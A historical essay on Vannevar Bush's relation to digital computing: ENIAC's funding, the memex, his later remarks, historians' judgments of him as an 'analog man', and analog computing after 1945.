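| | Bush's machine | Wiener's proposal | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Electronic | Electronic | Electronic |
| Number system | Decimal | Binary | Decimal |
| Program | On punched tape | Laid out on the machine | Set with cables and switches |
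| Logical decisions | None | Built in | Built in |

Nothing came of the proposal at the time. Writing eight years later, Wiener said that at that stage of the preparations for war his ideas "did not seem to have sufficiently high priority" for immediate work. He does not quote a reply from Bush or say who else took part in the decision. Still, ENIAC had shown by 1948 that electronic computers worked, so if Bush had told Wiener in 1940 that they would not, Wiener could easily have said so. He reports no such objection and describes the decision as one about timing.

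Wiener's next war project shows why an existing machine had the advantage. He wanted to predict where an airplane would be by the time a shell reached it. At Caldwell's suggestion, they tested the method on Bush's analyzer, which could serve as a ready-made model of the gun-control equipment. To use a new electronic computer, someone would first have had to invent much of it.

### ENIAC and the NDRC

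In April 1943 Mauchly, Eckert and John Brainerd, a more senior member of the Moore School faculty, wrote a proposal for the machine that became ENIAC, titled "Report on an Electronic Diff. Analyzer". *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* describes skepticism at the NDRC. The Moore School was not an elite institution, and it was proposing something unheard of. Even RCA, a large electronics company, had struggled to build fairly simple counting circuits. Stibitz, who was advising the committee, thought ENIAC would take too long to build to be useful in the war.

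Stibitz, who had designed the Bell relay computers, did not oppose digital machines, and his forecast about ENIAC was correct. ENIAC's builders promised to finish it by September 1944 for $150,000, but it was not ready until after the war and cost more than three times as much as planned. The worry about RCA's difficulties was closer to a doubt that the machine would work at all, and that doubt proved wrong.

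The Army was short of firing tables, so it had a more pressing reason to take the risk. Herman Goldstine, a mathematician and Army officer, was the liaison between the Moore School and the Ballistic Research Laboratory. He liked the proposal and helped present it to a committee at the laboratory, and the Army agreed to fund it.

Brainerd's group reportedly put "Diff. Analyzer" in the proposal's title to avoid opposition from Bush's associates, since the words suggested a machine of Bush's type. *Vannevar E. Bush*, a biography published by the IEEE Computer Society, reports this explanation but does not say who made the claim or what evidence they had. It also says the proposal went to the NDRC, while the other account says it went to the Army.

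There is a simpler explanation for the title. The Moore School was offering the Army an electronic machine to do the job of its differential analyzers faster, and the name made that purpose clear to the Army. "Diff." could also stand for "difference", which would suit a digital machine because it replaces continuous change with a series of small differences. Brainerd's group may well have worried about Bush's associates, but the title is weak evidence of it.

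If any of them did worry, the most likely were Caldwell and Harold Hazen, who had helped Bush build the 1931 analyzer, and Weaver, whose foundation had paid for the next one. All three held NDRC positions during the war. Owens reports that Hazen had predicted the Rockefeller analyzer would "mark the start of a new era in mechanized calculus". But neither account of the ENIAC proposal records what any of the three thought of it, and Caldwell had been supervising an electronic digital project until the year before.

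The NDRC helped pay for the Rapid Arithmetical Machine, so it was not opposed to digital methods in general. But for aiming guns, which required quick answers, engineers at MIT, RCA and Bell Labs developed analog computers during the war. According to *Military Roots*, these were less accurate than digital machines but much faster at the job.

None of these accounts cites a document showing that Bush rejected ENIAC, or even that he saw the proposal in 1943. By then he was directing the work of some 30,000 scientists and engineers, and someone well below him could easily have decided on a $150,000 request from the Moore School. He was responsible for the NDRC and had worked closely with several of its computing experts, so their caution may have reflected his own views. But the recorded doubts came from the NDRC, and Stibitz is the only person named as having them.

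## What Bush said after the war, and how historians judge him

In *As We May Think*, published in *The Atlantic Monthly* about five months before ENIAC ran its first real problem, Bush (1945) predicted that the arithmetical machines of the future would be electrical and at least a hundred times as fast as existing ones. A card or a strip of film would control them, and they would select their own data and deliver sheets of results every few minutes. Physicists had already built vacuum-tube equipment that could count 100,000 electrical pulses a second, ten times the rate Bush had assumed for the Rapid Arithmetical Machine in 1940.

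The forecast was about right. ENIAC originally multiplied roughly 70 to 350 times as fast as the relay machines at Aberdeen. Bush may have known about ENIAC, which the Army had not yet announced, so the essay is better evidence of his beliefs than of his foresight.

By then he clearly did not think vacuum tubes were too unreliable. He wrote that earlier inventors such as Charles Babbage had sound ideas for calculating machines but could not build them cheaply or keep them running. Mass production had changed that. A radio tube that would once have taken a master craftsman months to make now cost thirty cents, and Bush announced "an age of cheap complex devices of great reliability". ENIAC's record supports him, since its tubes failed at a rate of about once per tube every forty years.

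Bush still saw a limit to what fast arithmetic could do. He expected many uses for it in business and administration, but wrote that the new machine "will not take the scientist where he needs to go". Scientists would also need machines for higher mathematics. Some, such as the differential analyzer, already existed. Others would rearrange equations by strict rules or draw conclusions from premises, which he thought relay circuits could easily do.

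A logic machine made of relays is digital, like a punched-card machine, because each relay is either open or closed. Bush was therefore not defending analog computing. His mistake was to expect, as he had in 1936, that each kind of work would have its own machine. One general-purpose digital computer can do all these jobs, because a program can contain rules for rearranging symbols as well as for adding numbers.

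### The memex

The most famous machine in the essay is the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold all of a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. The user could link any two items, so that pressing a button below one brought up the other, and string many links into a "trail". In Bush's example, someone who wonders why the short Turkish bow outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades links an encyclopedia article to a history, then branches off into textbooks on elasticity. Even the memex was partly digital, because it stored pages as photographs but stored each link as a code, which a photocell would read as a pattern of dots.

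Microfilm was a reasonable choice in 1945. ENIAC's electronic memory could not have held a single page, while Bush expected microfilm to shrink a page a hundredfold in each direction. That would cut the page's area by a factor of 10,000 and fit a library of a million volumes into one end of a desk.

Bush also had reason to know the drawbacks of film. Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, describes his Rapid Selector, which he began in 1938 with money from NCR and Eastman Kodak. It was supposed to search 60,000 coded items a minute by running microfilm past a photocell. The film warped under heat and tension, and his team had no working machine until the fall of 1943.

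### Later statements

Between 1946 and 1948 Bush chaired the board that coordinated research for the armed forces, where he could have helped or hindered computer projects. Owens, Randell and Barnet record no decision he made there about a computer, so his chairmanship is not evidence for or against his skepticism.

Bush's later remarks about computers were often favorable. In "Memex II", a 1959 essay that Barnet quotes, he wrote that the memex could handle memory well and that "computing and analytical machines" could do the same for logical reasoning. He reserved artistic creation for people.

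In 1964 a television interviewer asked Bush about "the present day computer" and its future. According to the transcript, MIT's *Analytical Machines [Transcription of Video]*, he replied that machines that supplement human thinking would change people's grasp of the world as much as mechanical power had changed physical labor. He saw no danger in relying on them and compared stories about self-reproducing machines taking over civilization to fairy tales. He did not distinguish digital machines from analog ones, but his answer makes it unlikely that he thought little of computers.

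Bush returned to his imaginary desk in "Memex Revisited" (1967). The machine would now learn its owner's habits and build new trails by itself, even while the owner was away. He took the idea of a learning machine from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had built a mechanical mouse that could find its way through a maze and remember the route. Barnet finds that digital computing did not otherwise influence the design, although computers had been able to store data on magnetic disks since 1957. She also quotes a 1965 essay in which Bush objected that the brain does not work "by reducing everything to indices and computation". He was arguing there about how people should organize their records, not about whether digital computers were good at calculating.

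In his memoir *Pieces of the Action* (1970), Bush wrote that he had not invented the computer and "had little to do with that whole development." He explained that he had stayed away from the field after it turned to digital machines because a new generation had taken over, he could not have caught up with its techniques, and he "did not intend to look foolish." He was about eighty and looking back, so he may have tidied up the explanation. But he was admitting the limits of his own skills, and he did not suggest that the younger engineers had chosen the wrong kind of machine.

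The remark that sounds most hostile is also the least well documented. *Vannevar E. Bush*, the IEEE Computer Society biography, quotes him as exclaiming "Those damn digital computers!" The source is a 1992 article on the history of computing at MIT by Robert Fano, a computer scientist there, published eighteen years after Bush died. The biography gives no date, occasion or indication of whether Fano heard the words himself. He could well have, because Bush had retired to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1955 and served on MIT's governing board. Even if the quotation is exact, it shows irritation at most, since Bush could have been complaining about a bill, a breakdown or the machines that had replaced his own.

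### Was he an analog man?

*The Rise and Fall of Vannevar Bush* (2018), an article in the Science History Institute's *Distillations*, takes a common view of Bush, describing him as "an analog man to the end" who underrated the possibilities of digital technology. It credits him with one contribution to digital computing, the memex, and omits the Rapid Arithmetical Machine.

Bush's own writings support this verdict better than the article does. In 1945 he underestimated how many kinds of work a digital computer would take over, and in 1970 he admitted he had not kept up. But he did not underestimate its speed. Owens cites an October 1938 diary entry in which Warren Weaver recorded Bush's news that the government and NCR had already built equipment to do arithmetic at "almost unbelievably high rates".

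Barnet goes further than the Distillations article and writes that Bush knew little about the emerging field of digital computing. This is plausible for the 1950s, as Bush more or less confirmed, but wrong for the late 1930s, when he was designing an electronic digital computer.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "analog", which Care distinguishes. An analog computer may represent numbers by continuous quantities, or it may be a physical model that behaves like the system under study. Barnet often has the second meaning in mind. She calls the Comparator, a code-breaking machine that Bush developed for the Navy, analog because it mirrored the human task of searching and matching. But the Comparator counted how often the same letters coincided in two messages, which makes it digital in the usual sense.

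Bush liked machines that resembled their task. The shafts of an analyzer moved as the quantities in the equation changed, and he designed the memex to follow associations as he thought the brain did. The label "analog man" suits him in this sense, but not if it means that he avoided digital methods, since he used them in his work for the Navy and NCR.

In a 2020 *Physics Today* Q&A, Bush's biographer G. Pascal Zachary calls the analyzers computers of "the predigital era" and says they gave Bush the legitimacy he needed to become influential in Washington. On this view, their later obsolescence matters less, because by 1940 they had already helped make him the obvious person to organize war research.

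### Did he play down his own work?

Randell finds Bush's 1970 disclaimer hard to accept. Bush had started the Rapid Arithmetical Machine project himself, so Randell thinks Bush must either have forgotten it, "which seems unlikely", or deliberately played it down.

Others besides Bush left out the MIT machine. Investigators rediscovered the project during a six-year lawsuit over the ENIAC patent. The case involved more than 150 witnesses, but nobody who had worked directly on the machine testified, and the judge's 319 pages of findings, issued in 1973, did not mention it. Randell omitted it from his book on the origins of digital computers, published the same year, because he had not yet heard of it.

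Bush's disclaimer can be read more simply as an answer to the question of who invented the computer. Read that way, it is close to the truth, because his group never finished its computer and the people who did finish one owed his group little. Bush used the word "little", though Randell later paraphrases him as claiming to have had "nothing to do with" the invention.

It is still a strangely modest way to describe several years of work on an electronic digital computer. Secrecy seems an unlikely explanation. Owens connects the project's beginnings with code-breaking for the government, but Bush revealed in the same memoir that the Rapid Selector had become the basis of a highly classified code-breaking project, so he was willing to discuss such things by then. He may have thought that an unfinished machine did not count. Randell has good evidence that Bush left out something important, but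 much less evidence about why.

### Machines that taught mathematics

Owens is more interested in what the analyzers meant to the engineers who built and used them. He warns historians against finding "only anticipations of future developments" in old machines. The analyzers were built at a time when engineers at MIT, Bell Labs and the makers of naval gun-control equipment were all working on feedback and control, and few of them were trying to build a general-purpose computer.

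Owens traces Bush's approach to his education. The dean of engineering at Tufts College, where Bush studied, taught drawing as a language with its own vocabulary and grammar. Reformers of the period wanted engineers to learn calculus through graphs, instruments and practical examples. John Perry, a British engineer who led the movement, said a man learns to use calculus as he learns to use a chisel or a file. For his 1913 master's thesis, Bush built a surveying instrument that drew the profile of the ground as he pushed it along. It was a box slung between bicycle wheels, and its main component was a disc integrator like those in his later analyzers.

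Bush believed analog machines could teach. In 1928, defending the cost of the differential analyzer's predecessor, he wrote that a student could get from it "a grasp of the innate meaning of the differential equation". With the growth equation dy/dx = y, for example, a student watching the wheel and disc can see why the growth speeds up. A digital computer presents the same result in a column of numbers, and the student has to work out the reason from them.

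Bush's best example was a mechanic who had joined the project as an inexperienced draftsman and helped build the MIT machine. Nobody taught him differential equations, but he learned what they were by building and running the analyzer. When a professor got stuck, the mechanic could discuss the problem and often find out what was wrong. Bush said he had learned calculus "in mechanical terms" and "had it under his skin". When the Army built an analyzer at Aberdeen, Bush lent it the mechanic and insisted it pay him as a consultant, not as a machinist.

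Weaver made a similar point in March 1950, ten days after meeting with Samuel Caldwell about the obsolete Rockefeller machine. He wrote to Caldwell that it seemed a pity for MIT not to have an impressive analog computer, because of the "vividness and directness of meaning" of its processes. He thought the calculation in a digital electronic computer was "fairly deeply submerged".

This is weak evidence that analyzers taught mathematics well. It comes from Bush, who designed them, and Weaver, whose foundation paid for the largest one, and Bush was justifying an expense when he wrote in 1928. One gifted mechanic's experience does not show what an average student would learn. Weaver was recommending the analog computer for teaching, and he did not withdraw his view that the Rockefeller machine was obsolete.

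Owens convincingly explains why analyzers appealed to Bush and his colleagues. They had learned to think about mathematics through drawings and moving parts, and an analyzer let them keep doing so. But this background did not stop Bush from designing a digital machine, and it does not explain why the Rockefeller analyzer failed. Owens himself attributes that failure to wartime money, new kinds of problems and faster competitors.

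### Analog computing after 1945

Many critics of Bush assume that analog computing had already lost to digital by the end of the war. A University of Houston radio essay praises his 1945 predictions but identifies one fundamental error, his choice of analog over digital. According to the essay, the new digital computer had already made the Rockefeller analyzer obsolete by 1945.

That date is too early, because ENIAC was unfinished for most of 1945. The press was only then learning about the Rockefeller machine and hailed it as a great electromechanical brain. Caldwell's 1950 verdict was fair, but it applied to a computer that calculated with turning wheels.

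Other analog computers were doing well. Care describes how, after the war, manufacturers replaced the wheel and disc with an electronic circuit that charges a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The voltage V across a capacitor depends on all the current I that has flowed into it. If the capacitor starts empty,

V = (1/C) ∫ I dt

where C is a constant that measures its size. For example, a steady current of one millionth of an ampere, flowing into a capacitor of one millionth of a farad, raises the voltage by one volt every second. The circuit therefore keeps a running total, as Bush's wheel did, but has no heavy parts to accelerate. This removed the limit on speed that Richard Taylor had complained of at MIT in 1946.

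The accuracy of the new electronic analog computers still depended on the quality of their parts. They also needed a separate circuit for multiplication, because a capacitor can add up a quantity only over time, which ruled out Bush's method of multiplying with integrators.

Engineers used electronic analog computers to solve differential equations, model complex systems and simulate automatic controls. George Philbrick, one of the pioneers, had worked in the NDRC's fire-control division during the war. He then built a simulator for an aircraft company in his spare bedroom and started the first firm to sell operational amplifiers, standard components of these computers. Care notes that the machines on sale up to 1970 were still essentially electronic versions of the differential analyzer. He also cites the historian James Small's finding that analog computing had significant uses into the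 late 1970s.

The Rockefeller machine was therefore the last great analog computer only in the sense that it was the last and largest of the wheel-and-disc machines Bush designed. Analog methods remained in use even in electric power, the field that had first led him to computing. According to Care, engineers who modeled power networks made their final move to digital computers between 1960 and 1980.
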